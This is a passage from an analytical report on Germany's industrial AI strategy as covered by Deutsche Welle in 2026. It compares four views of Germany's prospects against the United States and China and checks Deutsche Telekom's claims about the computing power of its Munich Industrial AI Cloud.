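# Industrial AI as Germany's strategy to compete with the United States and China

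## What Deutsche Welle reported in February 2026

Germany is trying to keep up with the United States and China by applying artificial intelligence to manufacturing, where its firms are strong, while leaving consumer chatbots and the most expensive general-purpose models largely to others. The federal government and large companies such as Siemens, SAP and Deutsche Telekom promote this industrial AI strategy. The business reporter Nik Martin sets out the case for it in *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China*, published on 24 February 2026 by Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's publicly funded international broadcaster. His central claim is that Germany can compete without matching American and Chinese spending on consumer AI, because its manufacturers already have the skills and data that AI for factories needs.

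Industrial AI means AI that helps people design, make, move or maintain physical goods, such as a system that checks the welds on a car body. Frontier models, such as the strongest ones behind ChatGPT, are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and developers spend very large sums training them. Specialised models are usually much smaller, and developers train or adapt each one for a narrow job, such as detecting faults in one kind of pump. Developers train and run most AI models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line. "AI factory" is the industry's name for a data centre that trains and runs AI models, like the one Deutsche Telekom opened in Munich in February 2026; it makes no physical goods. The Mittelstand is Germany's small and medium-sized firms, many of them specialised manufacturers, such as a family company with 200 employees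 that builds only bottling machines.

### The argument in order

Martin starts in Munich with Telekom's new data centre, the Industrial AI Cloud, which has nearly 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and serves carmakers, machine builders and robotics firms. According to Martin, its purpose is to make Germany less dependent on American providers of computing power, although the chips themselves are American. The lead photograph's caption dates the launch to "last week" and its description to 5 February, but both are slightly off. Deutsche Telekom invited guests to the opening on 4 February, and eMove360's *Industrial AI Cloud by Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA* (2026) reported the ceremony that same day. The launch text from Telekom's IT subsidiary, T-Systems' *Germany's first AI factory for industry goes into operation* (2026), is dated 5 February, which probably explains the date in the picture's description.

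Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), told Martin that industrial AI lets Germany design smaller, specialised models and draw on more than a decade of data from the Mittelstand. Martin adds that these firms' records of production, logistics and machines are now invaluable for training. Krüger had been more guarded in an earlier statement for the T-Systems text, where he called the data a treasure trove but conceded that European industry had so far made only limited use of it for AI. According to KfW (2025), the state development bank, the average Mittelstand firm has 8.6 employees, and even in manufacturing 60% of these firms have fewer than five. Firms that small are unlikely to own long machine records fit for training a model, so a minority of larger companies must hold most of the useful data.

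Martin then turns to "trustworthy AI". Critics often describe the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, as a drag on innovation. Advocates of the German strategy reply that clear, enforceable rules give manufacturers a safe basis for deploying AI, and that this is a competitive advantage. Krüger's remark on trust is conditional, and it concerns infrastructure that firms trust enough to hand over their data, not regulation. A manufacturer can be content with the AI Act and still refuse to let a supplier see its process data. Martin's examples in this part are an industrial operating system that Siemens is developing with Nvidia and €2.4 billion that Bosch is spending on AI to improve quality control. These examples show that companies are investing in AI, but not that the regulation attracted the investment.

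Martin reports an Economy Ministry projection that widespread use of AI in industry could add at least one percentage point a year to real economic growth, starting in 2026, but names no document for it. According to Projektgruppe Gemeinschaftsdiagnose (2026), the group of research institutes that reviews the government's forecasts, the government in January forecast economic growth of 1.0% for 2026, which it cut to 0.5% in April. The projected gain from AI alone was thus at least as large as all the growth the government expected in January. Fiedler (2026), in *KI soll die Produktivität steigern*, summarised a review by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, which found estimates of AI's yearly boost to productivity over the next decade ranging from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. One point is towards the top of that range, but the review also warned that productivity could fall before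 it rises, which makes an immediate gain of this size hard to believe.

The article describes cautious managers as the obstacle. Ishansh Gupta, who leads AI and digitalisation at BMW, told Martin that German firms often try to perfect their AI products before rolling them out, while Chinese and American firms release imperfect versions and learn from users. Many German projects therefore never move from pilot tests to normal operations. Gupta also regards the technology as unfinished. Today's systems mostly detect correlations, whereas a causal model would let a manager ask how a strike in Poland would affect the supply chain and test a change of supplier before paying for one. Unnamed industry watchers say such models could be up to five years away, which fits poorly with a growth dividend that begins in 2026.

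The case for urgency rests on Germany's losses to China. German exports to China fell in 2025 to their lowest level in a decade, and Martin quotes the Rhodium Group, a New York research firm, on Berlin's need to "seize the controls" and set industrial priorities. The quotation is accurate, but *Germany's "China Shock" Revisited* (Barkin and Williams, 2026), from which it comes, is about economic policy towards China and argues for some protection of German industry against Chinese competitors. It warns that Germany's answer "cannot only be to 'run faster'". An AI strategy for factories can fairly be described as running faster, so the report supports it only partly at best.

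Martin cites the High-Tech Agenda, a federal programme that promises €18 billion before 2029 for AI and five other technologies. In *Federal Chancellor Friedrich Merz at the World Economic Forum in Davos*, Merz (2026) had also given Germany's large pool of industrial data as one reason to invest in AI gigafactories, the very large data centres that the European Union plans to co-fund.

The article closes with a doubt from Krüger, its main advocate for the strategy. Krüger expects industrial production to keep a big role for the next five to ten years, though not as the most important sector, and thinks Germany must slowly become a service economy, above all in digital services. If that is right, industrial AI gives Germany time for the transition but does not secure the future of its factories.

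### Manufacturing in the German economy

Krüger's doubt matters because Germany depends on manufacturing more than its large neighbours do. Manufacturing produced 19.7% of German gross value added (the value of output minus the goods and services used to produce it) in 2024, according to *Industrial sector in Germany remains stronger than in many other EU Member States* (2025) by Destatis, the federal statistical office. The EU average was 15.6%, and France's share was 10.6%. Manufacturing businesses with at least 20 staff employed 6.2 million people, according to a Destatis table (2024). That is more than one in eight of the 46.0 million people who worked in Germany in 2025, and including smaller businesses would raise the share.

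Manufacturing output and employment are both shrinking. Output fell by 1.3% in 2025, its third annual decline in a row, after a 4.3% drop in 2024, and Destatis (2026) recorded another decline in factory jobs. Manufacturing made up nearly 23% of value added in 2016, according to iwd, the information service of the German Economic Institute, and is now about a fifth of the economy. If the extra percentage point of growth in the Economy Ministry's projection had to come from manufacturing alone, ignoring any benefits to other sectors, factory output would have to grow roughly five points a year faster than it otherwise would.

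### The November 2025 version

Martin had covered much of the same ground three months earlier in DW's *Germany's industrial titans embrace the AI age* (2025), which also includes the ministry's percentage-point figure, the hesitant executives and the pilot projects that are never scaled up. The two articles differ on the AI Act. In November, Martin listed it among the burdens on German firms and reported critics' view that it was overly complex and vague. The February article presents it as a possible selling point, and neither article explains the change.

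The February article also left out two problems covered in November. The November article cited a survey by the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, in which more than a quarter of German firms expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years. It also quoted Alexandre Mendonca of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, on how hard German firms find it to hire AI specialists. Martin's other interviewee in November was the author Thomas Ramge, who said that the car industry needed AI to survive but that AI would not be enough. The February interviewees were Krüger, who had welcomed the Munich centre in Telekom's own announcement, and a manager at BMW. A DW video from January, *Europe's AI push could outsmart US and China* (Jelinnek, 2026), presented a European version of the same thesis through Thomas Saueressig, a board member of SAP, which supplies software for the Munich project.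 These differences don't make the thesis wrong, but the February article featured few people with any reason to argue against it.

### The commentary that followed

The most direct response to Martin's article was *Industrial AI*, published the next day in The Trumpet, an American magazine. The magazine belongs to the Philadelphia Church of God, a small Oklahoma-based church that interprets world events through biblical prophecy. *Industrial AI* quoted Martin's article at length as evidence that German engineers might make Germany more than a regional AI power. The French edition, *IA industrielle* (Michels, 2026), names the author.

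Several of its inferences have no support in what Martin wrote. Michels took Gupta's complaint about perfectionism to mean that Germany may already have the capacity to expand its computing power rapidly while it learns from others' mistakes, but Gupta had described a delay and had not mentioned computing power. Michels also suggested a critical role for Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, a former economics and defence minister whom Martin never mentions, and left out Krüger's closing doubt. A second piece in mid-2026, The Trumpet's *Germany Gambles on a Different Path for AI*, quoted DW again. It then argued from the Book of Daniel, which is not evidence about German industry, that Germany will gain the upper hand over the United States, first in an economic war and then in a military one.

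People who addressed the same question without replying to Martin offered more useful judgments. The most authoritative predates the article by two weeks. The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the federal government, gave Merz its annual report on 11 February. Its press release, EFI's *Künstliche Intelligenz muss in die Anwendung kommen* (2026), says that Germany and the EU are falling short of their potential in the economic use of AI despite a strong research base, and warns that national action alone will not be enough. The summary of the report, EFI's *Gutachten 2026* (2026), rates Germany's position in AI as relatively weak and finds the weakness less in research than in application. That is awkward for Martin's thesis, since application is where Germany is supposed to have its edge.

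About 47% of manufacturers use AI, but the BDI's *Artificial Intelligence as a Driver of Growth* similarly concedes that they often use it for administration and have yet to integrate it widely into production. As the industry's own federation, the BDI has reason to present its members as modern, so this admission deserves more weight than the optimism around it.

Industry and government figures shared that optimism. Gunther Kegel, president of the electrical industry's association, called industrial AI a real second chance for Germany in Table.Media's *Breaking out of stagnation* (2026), provided that policymakers set the right priorities. In August the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, said Germany probably would not win the race in large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, but was very well placed in AI that makes machines and factories smarter, according to the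 news agency dpa's *Reiche sees industrial AI as offering competitive advantage* (2026). GTAI described the Munich centre as an inflection point, though its job as a state agency is to recruit foreign investors.

The established press was less enthusiastic. For *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?* in *Fortune*, Forsdick (2026) interviewed Peter Koerte of Siemens, who believes Europe has a data advantage but pointed out that a company like BMW will not put its data on the internet and has to trust whoever trains a model on it. In October, Euronews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns Germany is falling behind in AI race* (2026) reported Huang's warning shortly before he and Merz were due to present a pact to speed up AI in German industry. Huang, whose company's chips fill the Munich centre, profits when Germany worries about falling behind, so his warning is weak evidence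 that it is. The newspaper commentary closest to Martin's position is Bergt (2026), *Deutsche Digitalstrategie*, a column in the Berlin daily *taz*, which argues that Germany can safely let the leading AI nations pull ahead but should not miss targeted investment in the fields that matter to it.

Bergt and Martin both assume there is a separate field where the leaders are not already ahead. Beniamino Irdi disputes this for China in the German Marshall Fund's *The AI Race Enters the Physical World* (September 2026). He writes that the United States leads in large language models, but that China is ahead in laying the groundwork for physical AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the world through robots, machines or vehicles. Martin had said China's lead was in consumer AI. If Irdi is right, Germany's chosen niche already has a strong competitor.

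## Four views of Germany's chances

Irdi's claim that China already leads in physical AI is one of several reasons people give for doubting the German strategy, and the doubters disagree with one another. Supporters think industrial AI is Germany's best chance. Others expect the countries with the most computing power to win everywhere, including in factories. Specialists on China tend to think that Chinese competition is the main danger and that companies cannot meet it alone. Some, including Krüger, expect that even very good factories will not be enough.

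One person or organization can hold several of these views, so they are better understood as arguments than as camps. Krüger holds the first and the last. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital companies, argued for computing power in August in *Make AGI preparedness a national priority* (2026). Three months later, it welcomed a draft EU strategy for industrial AI (Bitkom, 2026).

### Industrial AI is Germany's best chance

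Reiche put this argument most concisely in November 2026, when Telekom announced the expansion of its Munich data centre. The first wave of AI changed how people process information, Reiche said, according to a dpa report in the Bayerische Staatszeitung, and the next will change how they produce. Germany's chances depend heavily on that forecast. If the profits from AI keep coming mainly from chatbots, coding tools and other software, Germany is too late, and Reiche had already conceded in August that it would probably not win the race in language models. If the profits move to the factory floor, most of the competition is still to come, and German firms enter it with customers, machines and decades of process knowledge.

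In full, the argument runs:

1. The next large gains from AI will come in making things.
2. German manufacturers already hold the data that AI for production needs.
3. Small models trained on such data do factory jobs better than general-purpose models, and Germany can afford to train them.
4. German firms already sell machines and factory software around the world, so they have a way to bring the AI to customers.
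5. Therefore industrial AI is Germany's best chance of competing with the United States and China.

An essay in INSEAD Knowledge, the French business school's magazine, defends the first premise. It argues that nobody can know whether the huge bets on ever larger models will pay off for latecomers, but that the next phase will be won in robotics, manufacturing, chemistry, energy and logistics. The uncertainty about large models does not support that forecast, because language models could be a bad bet for Germany without factories being a good one. In Techvox's *The Plug Can Be Pulled*, the engineering professor Roman Dumitrescu makes the narrower and more defensible claim that AI is more an engineering revolution than a software one for a manufacturing region such as Ostwestfalen-Lippe in north-western Germany.

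Chancellor Merz is the most prominent advocate of using Germany's industrial data for AI. At an investment summit in Berlin on 19 October 2026, the day the economy ministry signed a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia, he called the Mittelstand Germany's biggest advantage. He then appealed to its owners: "Please open your doors for AI to make use of your data" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit*). The appeal suggests that access to this data is still limited. An essay in Fortune (2026) likewise called Europe's industrial know-how and data both valuable and underused. Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* proposes pooling anonymised production data for whole industries across Europe, building on Manufacturing-X, a German programme for exchanging data between manufacturers. Pooling would help most where a single family firm has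 too little data to train a model.

A Siemens blog post supports the third premise, but in a weaker form than the argument needs. According to the post, the most valuable AI systems in factories are "often" specialised models trained around engineering constraints, quality inspection and the running of the plant. Lüber (2025), in *AI from Germany*, similarly attributed the international success of German AI companies to specialised solutions. That article appeared on deutschland.de, which presents Germany to readers abroad, so its optimism is to be expected.

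The fourth premise is the most concrete. Siemens already sells simulation software to engineers, and with Telekom it now offers that software on the GPUs in Munich. In Kühn's launch announcement, *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich*, Cedrik Neike, the Siemens board member in charge of the business, promised drastically shorter simulation times, including for small and medium-sized firms. At the November event, Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, insisted that Germany must create value from AI itself, not just use it efficiently. This is a harder test than Reiche's, because a German carmaker that buys an American system may build better cars, but the profit on the AI goes to America. Both Neike and Höttges have a commercial interest in the positions they take.

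The third of the four premises matters most. If a general-purpose model, given a manual and a handful of examples, could inspect welds as well as a model trained on ten years of weld photographs, Germany's records would lose much of their value. A Chinese or American competitor could build an equally good inspection system without them. German firms would still benefit from their machines and customers, but they would no longer have anything in AI that others lack.

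Even the strategy's supporters do not think data and machines are enough. Euronews' *Wirtschaftsministerin* (2026) reported that Reiche called AI in German industry a "mega chance" at the government's Digital Summit on 3 November, and summed up the country's position as industrial knowledge with too little computing power. In Munich, Reiche went on to call computing power the factor that now decides where business locates. Advocates of the next view would put computing power first.

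### Computing power decides

The fullest German case for this view is *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer, 2025), written by two researchers at KIRA, a centre for AI policy, and Monika Schnitzer, the economist who chairs the German Council of Economic Experts. It begins with scaling laws, the observed pattern that models perform better when developers train them with more computing power. Newer "reasoning" models also improve when they use more computing power to work on a problem. A country with more computing power can therefore train stronger models and use them more widely. Fox and colleagues expect the leading AI nations to hand over more and more processes in business and administration, in part or entirely, to general-purpose AI, which would put countries without the computing capacity at risk of falling behind.

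The argument, with the additions that other authors have made, goes like this:

1. More computing power makes general-purpose models more capable, both in training and in use.
2. Such models will take over work throughout the economy, factories included.
3. Nobody can match them cheaply with older, smaller or freely available models.
4. Whoever controls the strongest models, and the data centres that run them, can set terms for everyone else or cut them off.
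5. Therefore Germany needs far more computing power, and perhaps frontier models of its own, even to stay competitive in manufacturing.

Fox and colleagues infer that general models should improve at factory tasks because they have improved at almost everything. Their one specifically industrial argument is about delay. A system that steers a complex production process needs fast answers, and a data centre close to the plant can supply them faster than a distant one. But that is a reason to build data centres near factories, whichever kind of model they run.

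Christian Cyron, who directs an institute for materials modelling, and Jenia Jitsev, who heads an AI laboratory at the research centre in Jülich, contradict Krüger directly. In *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open, frontier models*, they argue that specialised models for narrow tasks are not enough to secure technological sovereignty. Their main concern is access. Europe can use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but developers decide with each release whether to publish the parameters. Cyron and Jitsev add that nobody has yet shown that an older open-weight model can be adapted to match the next generation. They also argue that outsiders cannot judge a model's risks from its parameters alone, that those who build frontier models see new opportunities first, and that public research needs an open example of how to build one.

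Bitkom goes furthest, calling it plausible in its August paper that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks, will arrive between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. States that control AGI could gain lasting economic and military superiority over the rest. As an example of what dependence could mean, Bitkom points to June 2026, when an American export order barred foreigners from using two models from the developer Anthropic, which then shut both down at short notice.

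Holders of this view disagree about what Germany should do. Fox and colleagues set out three plans for the end of 2028. The smallest is to use general-purpose AI in parts of the economy. The largest is to use it everywhere and also train German frontier models, and it needs about seven times as much electrical power. Cyron and Jitsev want Europe to build its own models. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario of European decline, treats that as futile, according to the technology-policy analyst Frederike Kaltheuner. It proposes that Europe build data centres with American cloud companies in exchange for guaranteed access to American models, and also concentrate on robotics and industrial AI. The most alarmed advocates of computing power therefore recommend a good part of the strategy that Reiche and Merz already have.

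These texts also share authors and sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the argument than it would be if they were independent. Philip Fox co-wrote both the KIRA study and *Europe 2031*. Bitkom's paper draws on the KIRA study and on a report led by Maximilian Negele, who also co-wrote *Europe 2031*. This overlap is not evidence against the argument itself.

The argument depends on the third premise, that the leaders' advantage will last. If it doesn't, Germany could download or rent a nearly equal model, even if general models work best in factories. Sigl-Glöckner, Görlich and Marx (2026), in *Europe's AI Strategy*, published by the Berlin think tank Dezernat Zukunft, think the advantage will not last. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by four months on average and cost a fraction as much to run, so models are probably becoming a commodity. They also doubt that Washington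 would cut Europe off completely, because American developers need foreign customers. By their estimate, developers need about $800 a month from each of 220 million office workers in allied countries to earn the returns they expect. Without foreign customers, they would need $2,400 a month from each American office worker. Washington could still delay the release of the strongest models abroad, but they think this would matter mainly for cybersecurity and research.

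Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, writes that the gap between the best AI models and those behind them shrank from one or two years in 2023–24 to three or four months in 2026, as measured by the research organisation Epoch AI. A lasting lead would require that trend to break. *Europe 2031* predicts that it will, because AI will speed up its own development and Washington and Beijing will ban open models. Both could happen, but neither would continue the trend Kaltheuner describes. The scenario also emphasises the harm of doing nothing but omits the cost of spending money on a mistaken forecast.

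Computing power would still matter if the leaders' advantage faded, because running the models requires it. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues want more data centres to run them, and Kaltheuner accepts that European robotics and industrial AI need some, though far fewer than frontier models would require. The dispute is therefore mostly about training the largest models and how much to spend.

### China is the main rival, and companies cannot answer it alone

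For two decades Germany sold machines and cars to a growing Chinese economy. "The two economies used to be complementary; they're now functioning as competitors," Andrew Small of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told DW in February 2026. Barkin and Williams base their Rhodium Group report on the same observation. Their argument does not depend on AI, which is partly why it challenges the AI strategy.

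1. Chinese manufacturers now compete directly with German ones in machinery, cars and chemicals, in China, in Europe and in other export markets.
2. Their advantage rests largely on state policy and a cheap currency, and a company cannot offset these by running a better factory.
3. Governments can offset them, by protecting the home market, securing supplies of critical materials and steering investment.
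4. Therefore Berlin has to set long-term industrial priorities and defend them, because companies cannot do it alone.

Barkin and Williams list several pressures unrelated to how well German plants run. The yuan has lost nearly a fifth of its value against the euro since mid-2022, which makes Chinese goods cheaper in Europe. American tariffs have pushed some Chinese exports towards European customers. In 2025 Beijing restricted exports of rare earths and magnets that German carmakers need. GPPi (2026), a Berlin think tank, interprets these restrictions as an attempt to control the whole chain of industrial production and as a message to German companies to produce in China or work with Chinese firms. European car suppliers put their cost disadvantage at up to 35%, which software that cuts a factory's costs by a few per cent would not close.

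In *China shock 2.0*, a May 2026 study for the Centre for European Reform, Sander Tordoir and Brad Setser support the second premise more bluntly. They argue that Germany faces a structural loss of demand to a rival whose state distorts competition, and that it cannot treat this like earlier problems of competitiveness. A press report on the study, *Germany urged to stop admiring Beijing and wake up*, singled out "10,000 little giants", a Chinese programme that targets the specialities of the Mittelstand, the firms whose data Merz hopes to use.

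Barkin and Williams are the most specific about what Berlin has failed to do. Merz has concentrated on cutting regulation and completing the EU's single market. They accept both aims but want him to add protection. Without a credible threat to restrict access to the European market, they argue, China has little incentive to rein in its exports. The government was reluctant to favour local production in its new subsidies for electric cars, as France and Britain do. Almost a year after the rare-earth restrictions, it was still finalising a plan to diversify its mineral supplies. When they wrote, it had not begun work on a national economic security strategy promised for 2025.

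Barkin and Williams trace this hesitation to ordoliberalism, the German tradition in which the state sets the rules of competition but otherwise does not intervene. They want the government to choose industrial and technological priorities together with companies and support them with policy. They admit that this carries risks but consider the old approach far riskier. They do not say which technologies Berlin should choose. The High-Tech Agenda already names six, including AI, so their criticism applies mainly to the lack of measures to defend them.

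This view has much broader backing than the one about computing power. Barkin and Williams cite calls for a firmer response from the machinery association VDMA, the metalworkers' union IG Metall, the chief executive of BASF and the president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. *Germany*, a country study by the Berlin-based China research institute MERICS, reports that by spring 2026 business leaders were complaining that Berlin and Brussels moved too slowly to save or transform the German model. Manufacturers and their workers have an obvious interest in protection, but BASF is also investing billions in China and could lose a good deal if trade relations sour.

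The argument depends on its second premise, which Barkin and Williams qualify by counting ordinary technological catch-up among the causes of China's success. If Chinese companies win mainly because their products are better and their factories more automated, protection only gives German companies more time, and better German factories are the right answer after all. The third premise also has a problem. Barkin and Williams worry more about competition in other export markets than about shrinking sales to China, and a European tariff does not help a German machine builder competing with a Chinese one in Brazil.

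### Better factories will not be enough

Krüger told DW that manufacturing would lose first place and that Germany should turn to digital services, but did not say how to measure a sector's importance. Services as a whole overtook manufacturing in value added long ago. The forecast is more interesting if it means that manufacturing will stop being the leading industry, the one that provides the exports and that governments plan around.

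Krüger offered no detailed argument for it, so the premises have to come partly from people who share the conclusion or something near it:

1. Manufacturing will lose its leading place in the German economy within five to ten years, even if factories use AI well.
2. Buyers of physical goods increasingly choose them for the software and services that come with them.
3. Companies will earn most of the money from AI in software that makes it useful to people.
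4. German companies can build digital services that customers prefer to American ones.
5. Therefore Germany should use the years that industrial AI buys it to become strong in digital services.

eco, the association of the German internet industry, argues for the second premise. Physical products without a digital service strategy will find it increasingly hard to compete, it warns, and carmakers already feel strong pressure to add software and digital extras. The association represents companies that sell such services. Its argument is also compatible with industrial AI, because a manufacturer that sells a pump together with a system for predicting its faults is doing both.

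The economists Sigl-Glöckner, Görlich and Marx come closest to Krüger's view and support the third premise. They point out that the code surrounding an AI model, which lets people work with it, makes up more than 98% of the code in Anthropic's Claude, and that SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, a maker of AI coding software. They argue that Europe should put less money into training models and more into software that spreads AI through the economy, with governments as early customers. But they disagree with Krüger about hardware, and want Europe to expand its strength in chip-making equipment because foreign governments cannot do without it. Two of the companies they name, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German manufacturers.

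The economists Tordoir and Setser disagree more sharply. They warn that if the production of cars, machinery and chemicals concentrates further in China, innovation in the old manufacturing centres will erode. If they are right, Germany cannot let its factories decline and keep the innovative work around them, because much of that work consists of improving what the factories do. Barkin and Williams report that German carmakers are moving more of their research and development to China, which is some evidence for this view.

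Schnitzer, who wants far more computing power, is also unwilling to write off manufacturing. In *Eine Strategie für das KI-Zeitalter*, Privitera and Schnitzer (2025) argue that hardly any other country can turn ideas generated by AI into physical products as efficiently as Germany. Even if the strongest models come from the United States, someone needs the skill to make products with them. This reverses Krüger's forecast. If AI makes intellectual work cheap, prices may fall first in digital services, and the ability to manufacture complicated objects could become scarcer and more valuable.

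Krüger's conclusion depends most on the fourth premise, which neither Krüger nor eco nor Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues establish. A country can lose its industrial lead without gaining a digital one. Germany's best candidates for digital services are probably those most closely tied to its factories, such as Siemens's simulation software. It is hard to say whether their success would confirm Krüger's forecast or Reiche's.

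### What each view predicts by 2030

Few of these people have given a figure for 2030. The predictions here follow from their premises. Krüger's period ends sometime between 2031 and 2036, so only the beginning of that shift could be visible by 2030.

| View | Prediction for 2030 | Fact that would most damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial AI is Germany's best chance | German firms earn large sales abroad from AI in machines and factory software, built on data that competitors lack | General-purpose models match specialised ones at factory work without German data |
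| Computing power decides | Countries with the strongest general models also pull ahead in manufacturing, and Germany pays for access on their terms | Open-weight models stay within a few months of the leaders and do factory work about as well |
| China is the main rival | Without stronger protection and industrial policy, German manufacturers keep losing market share, however well they use AI | German manufacturers that use AI heavily win back market share without new protection |
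| Better factories will not be enough | Manufacturing's share of the economy has fallen further, and digital services bring in more of the growth | German digital services fail to win customers abroad while factory output and exports recover |

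## The Munich Industrial AI Cloud and who uses it

Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud in Munich is the easiest part of the German strategy to check because it already exists and has customers. Nine months after it opened, Telekom said the cloud was sold out. This is good evidence that organisations in Germany will pay for computing power, but weaker evidence that they will use it for manufacturing, since the named customers and partners include a language-model project, a legal software company and a drone maker.

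### A bank's old data centre

The site is a former data centre of the bank Hypovereinsbank, underground in Tucherpark, a Munich office district beside the Eisbach stream. Telekom, Nvidia and the data-centre company Polarise gutted it and refitted about 10,700 square metres in six months, according to Kühn. Planning had begun only around Pentecost 2025, according to heise online's *Telekom data center with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs being built in Munich*. Using an existing building probably made that speed possible, but it was awkward to bring equipment in. Ferri Abolhassan, who runs T-Systems, the company that sells the capacity, described moving about 250 truckloads through narrow tunnels in *Germanys first AI factory for manufacturing* (2026).

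Polarise (2025) said it was responsible for the specialised infrastructure, from the power supply to the server racks. It also installs and operates the hardware, according to heise online's report from the opening, *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half*. Telekom supplies the network connection, security and sales force. Water from the Eisbach cools the machines, and Telekom plans to heat the surrounding district with their waste heat. According to Abolhassan, the site draws 1.2 kilowatt-hours for every one that reaches the computers, compared with an industry average of 1.5.

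The first stage cost about €1 billion, or roughly €100,000 per chip. Abolhassan (2025) stressed in *We are building Europe's most modern AI factory* that Nvidia and Telekom were paying for it without public money, but did not say how much each was paying. Nvidia is also the main supplier, so part of its contribution presumably returns to it as payment for chips.

### What a customer rents

Telekom bought two types of Nvidia hardware for Munich. One is the DGX B200, a server with eight GPUs joined by very fast links. Telekom groups these servers into "SuperPods" of 512 GPUs, which suit the training of large models. These models are too big for one chip, so developers spread them over many GPUs. The GPUs have to exchange results constantly, and slow links would leave expensive chips idle.

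Each RTX PRO server holds several RTX PRO 6000 cards, which descend from the graphics cards in engineers' workstations. The servers are well suited to three-dimensional images, digital twins (computer models of real products or plants) and running smaller AI models, jobs in which each card can do much of the work alone.

Telekom has not given the exact mix of GPUs, but Abolhassan wrote in February of "over a dozen" SuperPods. If there are 13, they contain 6,656 B200 chips, which leaves about 3,300 of the 10,000 GPUs for the RTX PRO servers. This is only an estimate, but it helps explain several of Telekom's other figures.

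Customers can rent this hardware in three ways. For example, a pump manufacturer that wants to recognise worn bearings from vibration data can book bare GPUs and bring its own software if it has AI engineers. It can also book GPUs together with a trained model from Telekom to adapt. Or it can pay Telekom to build and run the whole system, which costs more but requires the least expertise.

SAP adds a layer of business software, its Business Technology Platform, on which companies build applications and connect them to their SAP systems. The pump manufacturer could then set up an application that orders a spare part when it receives a warning about a bearing. Many companies already use SAP's products, and heise online reported that Telekom was counting on SAP to bring in a good part of the users. Siemens adds Simcenter, its simulation software.

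Telekom was also targeting markets beyond factories. Deutsche Telekom's *For a sovereign Germany* (2025) lists infrastructure for public institutions and security as the first use of the joint offer with SAP. Abolhassan's February text also names defence among the target customers.

### Half an exaFLOPS and 450 million people

Telekom puts the centre's computing power at up to 0.5 exaFLOPS, or 500 quadrillion calculations a second. According to Kühn, this would let all 450 million EU citizens use an AI assistant at the same time. GTAI's *Giant Data Center Up and Running in Munich* (2026) repeated the comparison a month later and attributed it to Telekom.

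A simple calculation shows that it is wrong. Shared equally, 0.5 exaFLOPS gives each person about 1.1 billion operations a second. Language models generate text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and need roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, would produce one token about every two seconds and take four minutes to write a 100-word answer. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for every token would take more than six hours.

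However, Telekom's figure is itself odd. Spread over 10,000 chips, it comes to 50 teraFLOPS (trillion operations a second) per chip. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) lists 36 petaFLOPS for an eight-chip server in the 8-bit arithmetic that AI often uses. That is 4,500 teraFLOPS per chip, or ninety times as much.

The likely explanation is numerical precision. A chip calculates faster when it stores each number in fewer bits. AI models tolerate rounding well, so developers commonly run them with 16, 8 or 4 bits per number, while engineering simulations often need 32 or 64. Schindera announced the 0.5 exaFLOPS in *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe* in November 2025 without stating a precision. The table applies Nvidia's ratings to the estimated 6,656 B200 chips. For the 4-bit and 8-bit rows, it uses the lower of Nvidia's two ratings, because the higher one assumes the chip can skip many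 zeros in the calculation.

| Bits per number | Rating of one B200 chip | 6,656 chips together |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9,000 teraFLOPS | 60 exaFLOPS |
| 8 | 4,500 teraFLOPS | 30 exaFLOPS |
| 32 | 75 teraFLOPS | 0.50 exaFLOPS |
| 64 | 37 teraFLOPS | 0.25 exaFLOPS |

The 32-bit total matches Telekom's number almost exactly. The two lower rows come from Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*, an environmental document for the board with eight B200 chips. It gives the 32-bit figure as 600 petaFLOPS, which must be a misprint for teraFLOPS, since the chip would otherwise be faster at 32 bits than at 4. Nvidia lists 160 teraFLOPS, or 80 per chip, for a closely related product with two Blackwell chips, which supports the correction.

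The match could still be a coincidence, since it depends on there being thirteen SuperPods and leaves out the RTX PRO cards, which can also do 32-bit arithmetic. If it is not a coincidence, Telekom advertised an AI data centre with a figure that understates its computing power for AI about sixtyfold, and then based the chatbot comparison on that figure.

The claim seems more plausible at 30 exaFLOPS. Each of the 450 million people would get about 33 tokens a second from the tiny model, faster than people read, or one token every three seconds from the 100-billion-parameter model. Real speeds would be lower, because chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching data from memory instead of calculating.

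Memory is the tighter limit. The B200 chips have about 1.2 million gigabytes in total, or 2.7 megabytes per EU citizen. During a conversation, a model has to store data on every token so far, and even a small, memory-efficient model needs around 30 kilobytes per token. Each person would have room for fewer than 90 tokens, including both question and answer.

The numbers would be reasonable, even with a large model, if everyone in the EU had access but only one person in a hundred was waiting for an answer at any moment. People use chatbots roughly this way, though it isn't what "at the same time" means.

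Telekom also said that the centre raised AI computing power in Germany by around 50%. According to heise online's report from the opening, this figure is relative to the AI capacity that customers could book in Germany at the time, which excludes machines that companies and research institutes keep for themselves. The same report described the site as one of the smaller AI data centres then planned in the country.

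### From a third full to sold out

Demand grew quickly in 2026, but the published reports do not fit together at first sight:

- In February, Kühn wrote that existing customers were using more than a third of the capacity.
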